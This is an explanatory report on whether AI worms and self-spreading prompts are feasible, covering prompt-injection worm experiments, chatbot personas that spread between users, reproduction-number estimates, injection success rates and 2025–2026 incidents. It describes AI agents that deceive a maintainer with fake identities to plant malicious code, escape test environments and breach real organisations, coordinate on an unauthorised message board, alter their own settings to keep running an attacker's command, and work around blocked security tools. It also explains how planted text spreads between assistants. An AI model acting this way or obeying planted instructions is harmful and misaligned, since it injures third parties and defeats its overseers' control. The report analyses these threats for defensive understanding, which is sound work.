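In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade someone who had not agreed to take part in any experiment. AISI was running a hacking exercise in which the agents had internet access and the developers' misuse filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer rejected the code.

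AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions of various kinds in 10 of its 122 runs, almost all of them by Mythos 5. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. It is still unclear how far the agent thought the situation was a fictional test, and the cases are too few and the conditions too unusual to show how common the behaviour would be elsewhere.

People had used the same method before. In 2022, several accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, to share control of the project. A contributor who gained that control planted a back door in early 2024, and a Microsoft engineer noticed it by chance weeks later. That campaign took more than two years of work. The incidents at AISI all happened within four days, and the agent chose the method itself.

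The episode is good evidence that a model can pick a human target and plan a deception with very little human effort. It isn't evidence of a worm, because the agent wanted the maintainer to approve code rather than pass on a message, and nothing suggests that it was trying to copy itself. The defence was also ordinary, since a person checked a stranger's work before accepting it. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on people staying alert. Busy maintainers may not always do so if such approaches come to take so little effort that they arrive every day.

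So far, the evidence on persuasion suggests that this is social engineering that has become cheaper and may be better targeted. The self-spreading personas are harder to classify this way, because their users weren't tricked into opening anything and often posted the text enthusiastically.

### What the persona users posted

The typical case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* starts in April 2025, with a ChatGPT user who reports that they "awakened" a character in the chatbot. A few weeks later, the user introduces the character on Reddit with a long manifesto about its consciousness, most of it written by the model. The pair call themselves a "dyad". They often post about "the Spiral", a mystical symbol of self-awareness and growth, and the user gradually stops posting about earlier interests.

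Most pairs then started a project. Besides the seeds and spores, they set up forums and websites for such characters and campaigned for AI rights. Some manifestos were openly meant for the training data of future models. Adele Lopez, who wrote the essay, considers many cases benign but thinks most of the characters reinforced their users' false beliefs.

Lopez collected her cases by hand and avoided using AI to find or record them. When a reader asked how many people were affected, she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and estimated the total at between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She rarely saw the conversations behind the posts, and she had no way of finding people who talked to such a character and told nobody. This matters for the comparison with worms because posting will always look like a typical symptom in a sample of people who post.

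### Contagion or a common source?

Much of Lopez's evidence suggests that the cases had a common source rather than spreading from person to person, as when many people fall ill after eating at the same restaurant. Cases surged at the start of April 2025, a few days after an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. She could trace almost all of them to ChatGPT. They became less frequent in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. Some users were upset that others had "copied" their insights, which suggests that both had reached the same ideas separately.

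The few transcripts that Lopez found also provide some evidence of contagion, because the user had often begun with a seed from somewhere else. In one, the seed produced a character immediately, and within about a day the user had started a project apparently meant to spread more seeds. That completes the cycle once, although Lopez notes that the user's saved settings and earlier chats might have contributed. Showing a chain would require a second person who pasted in this user's text and then spread it further.

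Her trials don't show how much the seeds contribute, because she doesn't compare them with otherwise similar chats that began without a seed. If the same characters appeared nearly as often without one, the seeds would be more like by-products of the outbreak than its cause.

One reader compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. The other protein could already take the new shape, so the prion doesn't carry a design for it. A seed might likewise trigger a tendency the model already has, in which case its text would explain little about the character that appears.

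An experiment on AI agents gives this idea some support. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for texts that would lead agents to adopt a cause and pass it on. The causes ranged from whale conservation to the dominance of AI over people. A model rewrote the texts over many rounds, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. Whatever the cause, the successful texts tended to acquire the same themes, including consciousness, persistence, "resonance" and science-fiction role-play. These texts closely resemble Lopez's Reddit posts, even though no chatbot users took part in the experiment.

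The resemblance has other possible explanations, however. The 2026 models may have learned these themes from the 2025 posts. Also, Kimi K2.5 did all the rewriting in one of the two experimental settings, so its habits could have shaped every text there.

The experiment also shows that a message can keep spreading after its content has changed. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed some texts through ten agents in a row. One began with a demand for AI rights but lost it, keeping only a promise to treat the next agent as a real mind. The texts that kept their original meaning usually told each agent to copy part of them word for word. Similarity between characters on Reddit may therefore be a poor guide to whether they descend from the same text.

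Agents were much easier to protect than people are likely to be. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped almost all of the spread. People can't be warned as reliably, and those who are already attached to a character may take a warning as an attack on the character.

### Training data and imitation

The characters could also have spread through the training of new models. Commenters on Lopez's essay mentioned Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, whose strange conversations people shared widely online. Later models may have learned the character from those posts. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes a collection of 4,536 stories by 12 models, built to trace this kind of transfer. For some stories, the models' standing instructions identified them only as Sydney, so any further resemblance to the original would have to come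 from their training.

Another commenter, John David Pressman, had posted similar passages about self-awareness from a Llama model in September 2023, long before Lopez's cases. The similarity could come from a tendency that language models share or from text they were all trained on. If the character spreads through training data, people help to spread it, but they may do so without being persuaded of anything. Someone who posts a Sydney conversation to laugh at it adds to the training data just as a believer does.

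Models also imitate the person they are talking to. Lopez found a few characters that opposed the Spiral, and she thought they merely reflected their users' opinions. In the same way, a user who hopes to find a conscious being may get a character that claims to be one, and then take its agreement as confirmation.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and the users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. These were unusually severe cases, many of them from a support group, so the percentages don't describe ordinary users. The study also looks only at each person's conversations with a chatbot, so it can't show whether a belief passed from one person to another.

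### Infected hosts or sincere believers?

The simplest explanation, suggested by a commenter known as nostalgebraist, is that people posted because they believed what the characters told them. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in danger and that a Reddit post could help will probably write one. That may be misguided kindness, but nostalgebraist saw no need to call it parasitism. He compared Lopez's approach to an account of Christianity that describes how the Bible "infects" people but never mentions what Christians believe.

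Another commenter thought such an account of Christianity would be illuminating, since claims that help a text spread will become common whether or not they are true. nostalgebraist replied that identifying those claims requires asking why people choose to pass them on. Lopez agreed that many users acted out of kindness or curiosity, but she thought the characters also encouraged users to overestimate their own importance. In her view, users' good motives don't make the relationship any less parasitic.

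The way the personas spread looks more familiar under nostalgebraist's explanation, because sincere believers have always spread religions, political causes and chain letters. If the users were sincere, that is enough to explain why they were willing to post.

A seed like the ones they posted can be short and say little, because the model that receives it supplies a character who will talk to the new reader for weeks, answer objections and suggest what to post next. A chain letter has to persuade the reader through its text alone. ILOVEYOU and ordinary phishing campaigns don't work the way seeds do either, so if seeds regularly lead one user to recruit another, the personas have a new way of spreading.

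Whether they do is still an open question, and Raymond Douglas suggests one way to approach it in *Persona Parasitology*. He argues that the pattern in the text is what reproduces, while the character is more like a symptom. If such patterns compete to spread, he expects them to split into distinct strains. Some would suit long private relationships, where the pattern benefits from not harming the user. Others would suit public posting, where the user only has to function long enough to post.

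Douglas wrote that if the characters still looked much the same in late 2026, it would count against strong selection. It is now late 2026, and a proper test would need a new collection of cases, gathered more systematically than Lopez could manage alone, with a record of whose text each new user had pasted in. Researchers could then use that record to count how many others each user recruited, and so judge whether the personas could keep spreading without a model that produces them unprompted.

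## Do real systems give an AI worm the automation it needs?

A prompt worm needs agents that read strangers' text, follow the instructions in it, and send or save a copy without anyone checking. Skeptics doubt that enough real systems work this way, and the designers of Morris II partly agree. They have written that a person can stop the spread when an email assistant only suggests replies. The safeguard they propose in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) also relies on a person. A program compares each draft with the emails the assistant has just read and, if they are suspiciously similar, prompts the user to decide whether to send the draft. In the designers' tests, the program could catch every copy of the worm, with a false alarm for about one harmless email in 66.

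Some agents act on strangers' text without approval. A worm can keep growing only if enough of them do that each infected agent infects, on average, more than one other (a reproduction number above one).

### A worked example

For a prompt worm, the reproduction number is roughly the product of four quantities:

R = n × u × p × f

Here n is the number of items, such as emails or files, that an infected agent sends before somebody cleans it, and u is the share of those items that reach agents able to act without approval. The variable p is the chance that such an agent obeys the planted text, and f is the chance that the copy it makes is intact enough to work on the next agent.

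Suppose an infected agent sends 40 items, 10% of them reach unattended agents, half of those agents obey, and 80% of the copies survive intact. Then R is 40 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the outbreak grows. If people review what the agents send and stop nine in ten copies, R falls to 0.16. If nobody reviews anything but the agents obey only 3.8% of the time, R is about 0.12. Either change ends the outbreak within a few rounds. The inputs are illustrative, though the 3.8% comes from a test of a recent model.

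A low obedience rate does more to prevent worms than to prevent ordinary prompt injection. If an attacker emails 1,000 unattended agents and 3.8% obey, the attacker has 38 victims. If each compromised agent then infects an average of 0.12 others (R = 0.12), copying adds only about five more.

Zhang and colleagues projected a far higher reproduction number for AgentWorm, 21 to 32. Their assumptions about contacts and clean-up give each infected agent about a hundred contacts, all with unsupervised agents. If only one contact in ten were with an unsupervised agent, their formula would still give about 3.6 to 6.8. An infection that goes unnoticed for long enough can spread even where few agents are vulnerable.

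The two calculations differ mainly in how many contacts they assume, and testing a single model can't settle that number. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly treats the reproduction number of harmful behaviour that passes between agents as something to estimate for each deployment, because repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold.

### How often models obey

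Newer models follow planted instructions much less often, at least in their developers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) reports on the attack model that also found OpenAI's self-copying prompts. In a replica of a public prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, about 3.8% of "stronger" injections worked, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

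OpenAI also gives a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol against direct injections, in which an attacker uses the conversation itself to try to override the model's standing instructions. A worm arrives in an email or a file, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports a rate below 4% in what appears to be the same test. It gives reasons to think that 3.8% is too high for real attacks and also reasons to think it is too low. The GPT-Red system could try each attack on the model and revise it, but a worm's author can't test attacks on every agent the worm will meet. The test also left out the filters and other safeguards that surround a model in a product. Attacks that the system found against one model didn't always work on others, which is a problem for a worm that has to spread between products.

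However, Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on strong attacks and kinds of task kept out of its training, and it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. Some of these had already worked on other models, so ordinary attacks should succeed less often. But if a worm's author could write attacks this strong, p would lie between 11% and nearly 50%, and R in the worked example would lie between 0.35 and nearly 1.6. The same model could therefore stop the worm or only slow it, depending on the quality of the planted text.

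An outside company, Trajectory Labs, has compared models from different developers. Anthropic commissioned the test and describes it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode is an automated check on the agent's actions. Trajectory Labs tried 72 planted attacks ten times each:

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded | R in the worked example |
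|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% | 0 |
| The latest Claude models, without the check | 0.09% on average | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with its automated review | 5.83% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% | 0.61 |

Anthropic paid for this comparison with its main rival, and OpenAI updated its automated review shortly before the results came out. Trajectory Labs had prepared the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to any of the models in the table. The zero is therefore good evidence that a fixed text written for one model can fail completely on its successors, but weaker evidence about an attacker who keeps trying new attacks.

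These tests counted harmful acts such as stealing data or committing fraud. To spread, a worm only needs a model to repeat its text, and a model may be more likely to do that, as Kimi-K2.5 was in the AgentWorm trials. A model that refuses to steal data could therefore look safer against worms than it is.

Many agents also run on other models, such as the five in the AgentWorm trials, where 22% to 62% of first attempts succeeded. An OpenClaw user who picks a cheaper model does not benefit from OpenAI's training. Worldwide, p is an average over all the models people have installed, and only some of those are the newest ones.

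### How well copies survive

The worked example's 80% for copying is also uncertain. In a test of Morris II, the worm's text passed through a chain of 20 simulated employees' assistants. The rate at which assistants both copied the text and carried out its task stayed above 90% until the eleventh hop, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth. But each assistant in that test was given the worm's email, so the result doesn't account for cases in which an assistant never retrieves it.

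*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found lower rates when assistants had to keep the text in memory and later write it into an unrelated file. The assistants reproduced the attacker's goal in 69% of the files they wrote, and the instruction to spread it word for word in 55%. Two of the four models did so about half as often. At 55%, R in the worked example would be 1.1, barely enough for growth.

### What people approve

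Few of the AI agents that companies run on Anthropic's models seem to have been writing to strangers unsupervised in early 2026, which gives skeptics some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, a category that includes emailing a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent.

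Claude classified each call from what it could see of it, and a person may have reviewed some of the work later. The study also covers only one company's models. A person who is involved "in some way" may have started the task and then left it unattended, which would not stop a worm.

As programmers get used to agents, they give them more freedom. New users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reasonably sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That can work well for a coding mistake, which the programmer can undo, but an email carrying a worm has already been sent by the time anyone interrupts.

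For a long time, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with them switched off.

A high approval rate might only mean that most requests are safe, so Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous ones. It had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

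The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. People may also notice a strange paragraph in an email more easily than a dangerous command. But if people caught only 13.6% of the worm's copies, R in the worked example would fall from 1.6 to 1.38, and the worm would keep growing. A check that caught 89% would lower R to 0.18. The assumption that review stops nine in ten copies is therefore much closer to auto mode's result than to the testers'.

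People review an AI's work better when they have fewer and more meaningful decisions to make. The same users who approved 97% of single actions rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. The Morris II researchers' safeguard would benefit from this, because it asks the user only about drafts that look suspicious.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. This makes the skeptics' objection harder to apply, because an agent that acts without asking its owner may be checked far more effectively than one that asks about everything. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work, auto mode's check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

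There is less evidence about email agents, but OpenAI has shown what can happen when one acts on its own. In a test that Gizmodo describes, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent read it while drafting an out-of-office message, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. The only step of a worm missing from the test was copying the planted instructions into the outgoing email.

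OpenAI's Atlas browser offers a "Watch mode" that requires the user to confirm sensitive actions such as sending a message or making a payment. A prompt worm is easiest to stop at this step, if the user reads the message before confirming. OpenAI doesn't expect training alone to be enough. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the company's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

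### When people pass the files on

A worm can also spread where people control every exchange. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated groups of people who each had a private assistant running on OpenClaw. The assistants could not contact one another and acted only when their users asked them to read, write or edit a file. A user might ask for a summary of a report and later for a handover note, then give the note to a colleague, whose assistant would read it.

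The attack began with planted text in a file. An assistant that read the text saved the attacker's goal in its memory, along with an instruction to include the goal in later files. Before handing over a new file, the assistant sent it to the attacker's server, which inserted a copy of the planted text. The server also gave the attacker a copy of everything the assistant wrote.

In the larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three infected files at the start, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants infected early spread the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others each. That average fell below one once few uninfected assistants remained.

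Assistants that read an infected file usually adopted the attacker's goal, in 69% of cases with Luna and in all cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The spread depended more on how often assistants read such a file, and only 18% to 55% of readings by uninfected assistants involved one. Luna belongs to the same GPT-5.6 series as Sol, so its 69% is a reason not to treat 3.8% as a limit. But the two figures measure different things. Some of the goals in the simulation were as harmless as remembering that the user prefers Coca-Cola, which a model has little reason to resist.

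Having users involved at every step did not help here because the simulated users never inspected an assistant's memory or the files it produced. Real colleagues would sometimes notice an odd passage in a handover note, but people often ask an assistant to summarise a file so that they don't have to read it.

The setup also favoured the attack because all the assistants in a simulation ran the same model, and the researchers had tuned the planted text to that model. A company that restricts where its agents can send files would cut them off from the attacker's server, and the text would then degrade as it passed from one assistant to the next. By default, OpenClaw doesn't restrict which public websites its agents can send files to.

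Tuning the attack against stronger models was also expensive. Finding text that spread reliably among Luna assistants took 4,002 trial jobs. The researchers stopped a similar search against xAI's Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. They conclude that stronger models make a working attack more expensive to find but do not rule one out. That is plausible, since Luna had also looked resistant at a comparable stage, but two models are too few to show how fast the cost is rising.

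### If unattended agents become common

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler says he thinks the conditions for a large outbreak will soon be in place. He imagines attackers who have spent months or years listing email addresses, web forms and messaging accounts, but who are waiting because too few of the owners have an AI reading their messages. He expects most people to have such an AI by late 2026 or early 2027. He also expects open models to match the best commercial models of mid-2026, which would let attackers use them to write injections that no developer has seen. The worm he imagines would copy each victim's data to the attackers and send itself to the victim's contacts.

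In the worked example, Miessler's prediction corresponds to a rise in u, the share of items that reach unattended agents. The table shows the effect of that rise if nothing else changed.

| Share of items reaching unattended agents | Half obey, no review | Half obey, review stops nine copies in ten | 3.8% obey, no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
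| 60% | 9.6 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 14.4 | 1.44 | 1.09 |

If half of the agents obey, the worm starts to grow once 6.25% of items reach unattended agents, so even limited adoption would be enough. Good review raises that threshold to 62.5%, and a resistant model, which obeys 3.8% of the time, raises it to about 82%. With both, the worm would die out even if 90% of items reached unattended agents, with R at about 0.11. However, more agents would probably also mean more messages, because an agent can write far more than a person can. If each infected agent sent 100 items instead of 40, the resistant model alone would no longer stop the worm once a third of items reached unattended agents.

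Miessler gives no figures for how many people have an AI reading their email, and no evidence that anyone is holding back such lists. His idea that attackers are waiting is also hard to test, since there would be the same quiet period if they had failed or lost interest. His claim about writing injections has better support. GPT-Red found working attacks in many more scenarios than people did, and the search behind *Share-Borne AI Virus* used Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, with people stepping in when it stalled. He expects attackers to improve faster than defenders. OpenAI's results suggest the opposite for its own models, because it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and most attackers can't afford to search on that scale. Owners of agents that run on less protected models have more reason to share his worry.

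A worm is also unlikely to spread evenly. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of all infections. One file written by an assistant kept infecting readers for 41 of the simulation's time steps. For now, the skeptics' objection is a better argument against a worldwide outbreak than against a local one. Across all email users, each infection could cause well under one new infection on average, even while a worm spread quickly through a single company whose staff share files and all use the same agent.

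### Worms that need no one else's agent

The objection doesn't apply to model-driven worms, such as the Toronto worm that Guan and colleagues built, because these worms supply their own automation. Banning AI agents would protect a company from Morris II but wouldn't reduce its exposure to the Toronto worm.

Such a worm also has a reproduction number, but it depends instead on how many machines an infected one can reach, how many of those have a weakness the model can exploit, and whether the worm has enough processors to run the model. Human approval isn't a factor, because a worm that breaks in through an unpatched server doesn't need anyone's permission.

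## Has any AI worm spread in the wild?

As of mid-November 2026, nobody had published a confirmed case of an AI worm spreading in the wild. Ordinary worms have infected hundreds of software packages since 2025, and AI agents have broken into real organisations. But those worms didn't need a model to spread, and nobody has shown that the agents copied themselves.

### What would count as a case

A confirmed case would have to meet three conditions. The attack has to run on real systems whose owners had not agreed to a test. At least one victim has to pass the attack on to another. And the spread has to depend on something an AI model does.

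A worm has spread in the wild only if it has spread on real systems, which excludes some impressive demonstrations. In one run of Palisade Research's experiment, an agent copied itself between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. But those computers were test machines with weak defences.

The requirement about the model's work is the hardest to apply. A useful test is whether the worm would keep spreading if every AI model stopped working the day after its release. If it would, it is an ordinary worm, even if a model wrote every line of it. The CyberWire reports that researchers at Calif used advanced models to build a self-propagating attack on the messaging app WeChat in little more than a week. This is good evidence that AI makes worms quicker to write, but an attack written this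 way doesn't need a model to spread unless its developers design it to use one.

### Worms that spread without a model

Most of the real worms in this period spread through npm, a public library where programmers download ready-made JavaScript packages. Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025, ran when a programmer installed an infected package. It searched the computer for npm publishing tokens, then used them to publish infected versions of that programmer's own packages. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks thought, with moderate confidence, that a language model had helped write one of its scripts, but the worm spread entirely through stolen tokens.

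Its successors work in much the same way. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes a shared loop in which a poisoned package, once installed, steals publishing credentials and uses them to poison more packages. *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a wave called ChainDrop infected 444 packages in August 2026. Some of them were basic components that programmers download about two billion times a month.

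In October, a related worm got into the software kit of Tensorlake, a company whose platform runs AI agents. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) lists the settings files of AI development tools among the things the worm stole. The worm therefore targeted AI tools but did not use AI to spread.

SANDWORM_MODE, which the security company Socket disclosed in February 2026, made more use of AI. According to Kodem's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026), it spreads with stolen npm and GitHub credentials, and a separate module plants hidden instructions in AI coding assistants by connecting them to a false source of tools. SC Media reports that the module looks for assistants including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, and that the details it gathers leave the computer with the rest of the stolen data. The AI helps with theft, but the worm spreads with the same kind of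 credentials as Shai-Hulud. A separate analysis, Raj's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026), also treats the worm-like copying as a known feature and the poisoning of AI tools as an addition.

It isn't clear that SANDWORM_MODE ever passed from one victim to another. Kodem writes that the worm had already compromised at least 19 packages. But Socket's *SANDWORM_MODE* found that those packages came from two publisher accounts and had names that imitated popular software, so the attacker seems to have created them as bait rather than used the worm to take over existing packages. Socket also thought that the attackers were still testing the worm, partly because an engine for rewriting its own code was switched off. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) says the worm demonstrated a "new class" of attack on AI-assisted programming. That may fairly describe how the worm steals, but it doesn't show that the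 worm copies itself in a new way.

A worm called testmetest is harder to judge. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that researchers at the security company JFrog found it in 42 code repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners in October 2026. It combined stolen credentials with features of AI coding assistants that run code automatically. These features generally run commands listed in a settings file, so no model has to read the commands or decide anything. ChainDrop could start in a similar way when a programmer opened a project in VS Code, an ordinary code editor. If testmetest worked this way, it used the software around the model and would have kept spreading without the model.

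### Attacks that used a model but did not spread

In August 2025, attackers published poisoned versions of Nx, a tool for building software, in an attack known as "s1ngularity". The malicious code prompted AI assistants already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and other secrets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a program of this type, QUIETVAULT, which Google has seen in real attacks. The program didn't use the stolen secrets to infect other packages.

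The same report covers PROMPTFLUX, which news of "AI malware" often treats as self-spreading. It does try to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. It also prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. One version prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite the code completely and keep the rewriting instructions in each new version.

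However, Google found that PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into a device or network. Its developer had disabled some unfinished features, including, in one version, the function that would have installed the rewritten code, and Google concluded that the program was still in development or testing. Even a finished version would copy itself by ordinary means, and the model would change only the code's appearance, as in a polymorphic virus. It would count as an AI worm only if it needed those changes to get past antivirus software and spread.

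Google found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a program called PROMPTSTEAL in a live operation against Ukraine in June 2025. The program prompted an open-weight AI model to generate commands for collecting documents, then ran them. Google's account doesn't mention the program copying itself.

The compromise of Cline, an AI coding assistant, in February 2026 probably began with a prompt injection. Cline's developers used another AI agent to sort bug reports, and the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report's title could hijack that agent and give an attacker the credentials for publishing Cline. Days later, somebody published an unauthorised version that installed an AI agent on many users' computers. The agent was OpenClaw, the program that Zhang and colleagues attacked in their laboratory tests. But the injected text didn't travel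 with the software, and there is no evidence that the new agents infected anyone else.

Criminals have also tried prompt injection against individual programmers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. It looked like engineering guidelines but contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attack. When the company tested the file, Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of attempts and changed its own settings so that every later session would run the attacker's command. This attack has the reading and obeying steps of a prompt worm, outside a laboratory, but it lacks the copying step, since the article doesn't describe the agent passing the text to somebody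 else's agent.

By contrast, an attack reported four days later used the AI product only as a disguise. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that attackers altered an extension for Claude Code so that it opened a backdoor into the user's computer. The attack affected at most 5,000 users of the Cursor editor, and the malicious code would have worked equally well in any other extension.

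### The posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is the most likely place to find a prompt worm, because a planted post can spread there only if a model reads and acts on it. *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next* (Edwards, 2026) reports that researchers at Simula Research Laboratory found hidden prompt injections in 506 posts, or 2.6% of their sample, which implies a sample of about 19,500 posts.

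The posts were on a real network, but researchers can't establish a second hop by counting them. They would have to find an agent that read a planted post and published the same instructions, then show that another agent acted on them. People could have written all 506 posts themselves, given the bulk posting that *When Agents Talk* found. Edwards believes the network has every component a prompt worm needs, but he describes an outbreak as a possibility.

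An attacker on Moltbook might not have needed a worm. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found a faulty database that let anyone change any post on the site, and hundreds of thousands of agents were checking those posts every four hours. Until the site fixed the fault, an attacker could have given them all the same instructions without relying on any agent to repeat them.

### AI agents that carried out real attacks

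By late 2026, attackers were leaving much more of the work to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes Operation Snowball, in which an agent attacked a telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. A human chose the target network and otherwise sent messages as short as "Go on". When security software blocked one technique, the agent switched to another, and it wrote a replacement for a blocked tool. Malbear Labs reconstructed the attack from the agent's own records, and it is unclear whether the company checked the claims with the victims.

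Google reported another case that November, and considers it the first it has seen of AI finding and exploiting software flaws without human involvement. Kumari explains in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the system compared software before and after security updates to find the flaws they fixed, then wrote and launched attacks on those flaws. Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

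Much of this resembles what the Toronto worm's model did in the laboratory. But the telecom agent and Google's system attacked from the operator's side, and neither was reported to have copied itself, so neither was a worm. The Toronto worm copied itself largely with conventional software, so an attacker who already has a capable agent might be able to add copying without waiting for a much better model.

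### Agents that escaped from laboratory tests

Some of the best-known incidents of 2026 began in AI companies' labs. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cross writes that the intrusion lasted about four and a half days and that investigators recovered a record of some 17,600 actions. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used credentials they found online to get into a US Census Bureau site.

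Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the public library for the Python programming language. The package ran on 15 systems.

The people running the agents hadn't authorised these actions. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were apparently trying to find out how the test would score them. That is a serious failure of control, but an agent can leave its test environment and attack a company without copying itself. The Python package is slightly closer to a worm because it reached several victims. But 15 systems can each download the same package directly from the same library, which is only one hop. A second hop would require one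 of those systems to infect another, and nobody has reported that.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A message that persuaded its readers to attack and to repost it would have been a prompt worm, at least within OpenAI's group of agents. We can't tell from these totals whether any message did so. Text on a shared board also reaches every reader without being copied, as in Lee and Tiwari's shared histories.

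### What Chris Inglis claimed

Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency and later National Cyber Director under President Biden, said in an October 2026 article republished by Formosa Deportiva that "several breakout events over the past six months" had settled whether AI worms are plausible. He didn't name the events.

Inglis was talking about whether an AI worm is plausible, which takes much less evidence to show than a confirmed case. If he meant the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, they support him only in part. They show that AI agents can break into real organisations without a person directing each step, but they provide little evidence that agents can copy themselves. The experiments in Toronto and at Palisade provide better evidence of copying. Together, the incidents and experiments make an AI worm plausible, but they don't show whether one has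 spread outside a laboratory or how well one would spread there.

In the same article, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a vice-president of research at SentinelOne, dismissed Anthropic's work on household devices as "nifty stunt hacking" and said that nothing about it was "truly feasible or impactful". His criticism applies more to that experiment, which depended on an outside server, than to the Toronto worm.

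### How the candidates compare

The table applies the three conditions to each case. "Not shown" means that the public evidence can't settle the point.

| Case | Real systems | More than one hop | Spread depends on a model | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | Yes | Yes | No | May have helped write it |
| ChainDrop and Tensorlake | Yes | Yes for ChainDrop; not shown for Tensorlake | No | A target in the Tensorlake attack |
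| testmetest | Yes | Probably | Apparently not | Assistants' automatic features helped start it |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Yes | Not shown | No | Target, and helped steal |
| Nx | Yes | No | No | Helped steal |
| PROMPTFLUX | No | No | Not shown | Meant to disguise it |
| Cline | Yes | No | No copying | Probably let the attacker in |
| Moltbook posts | Yes | Not shown | Yes, if they spread | Target and possible carrier |
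| File aimed at Codex | Yes | No | No copying | Target |
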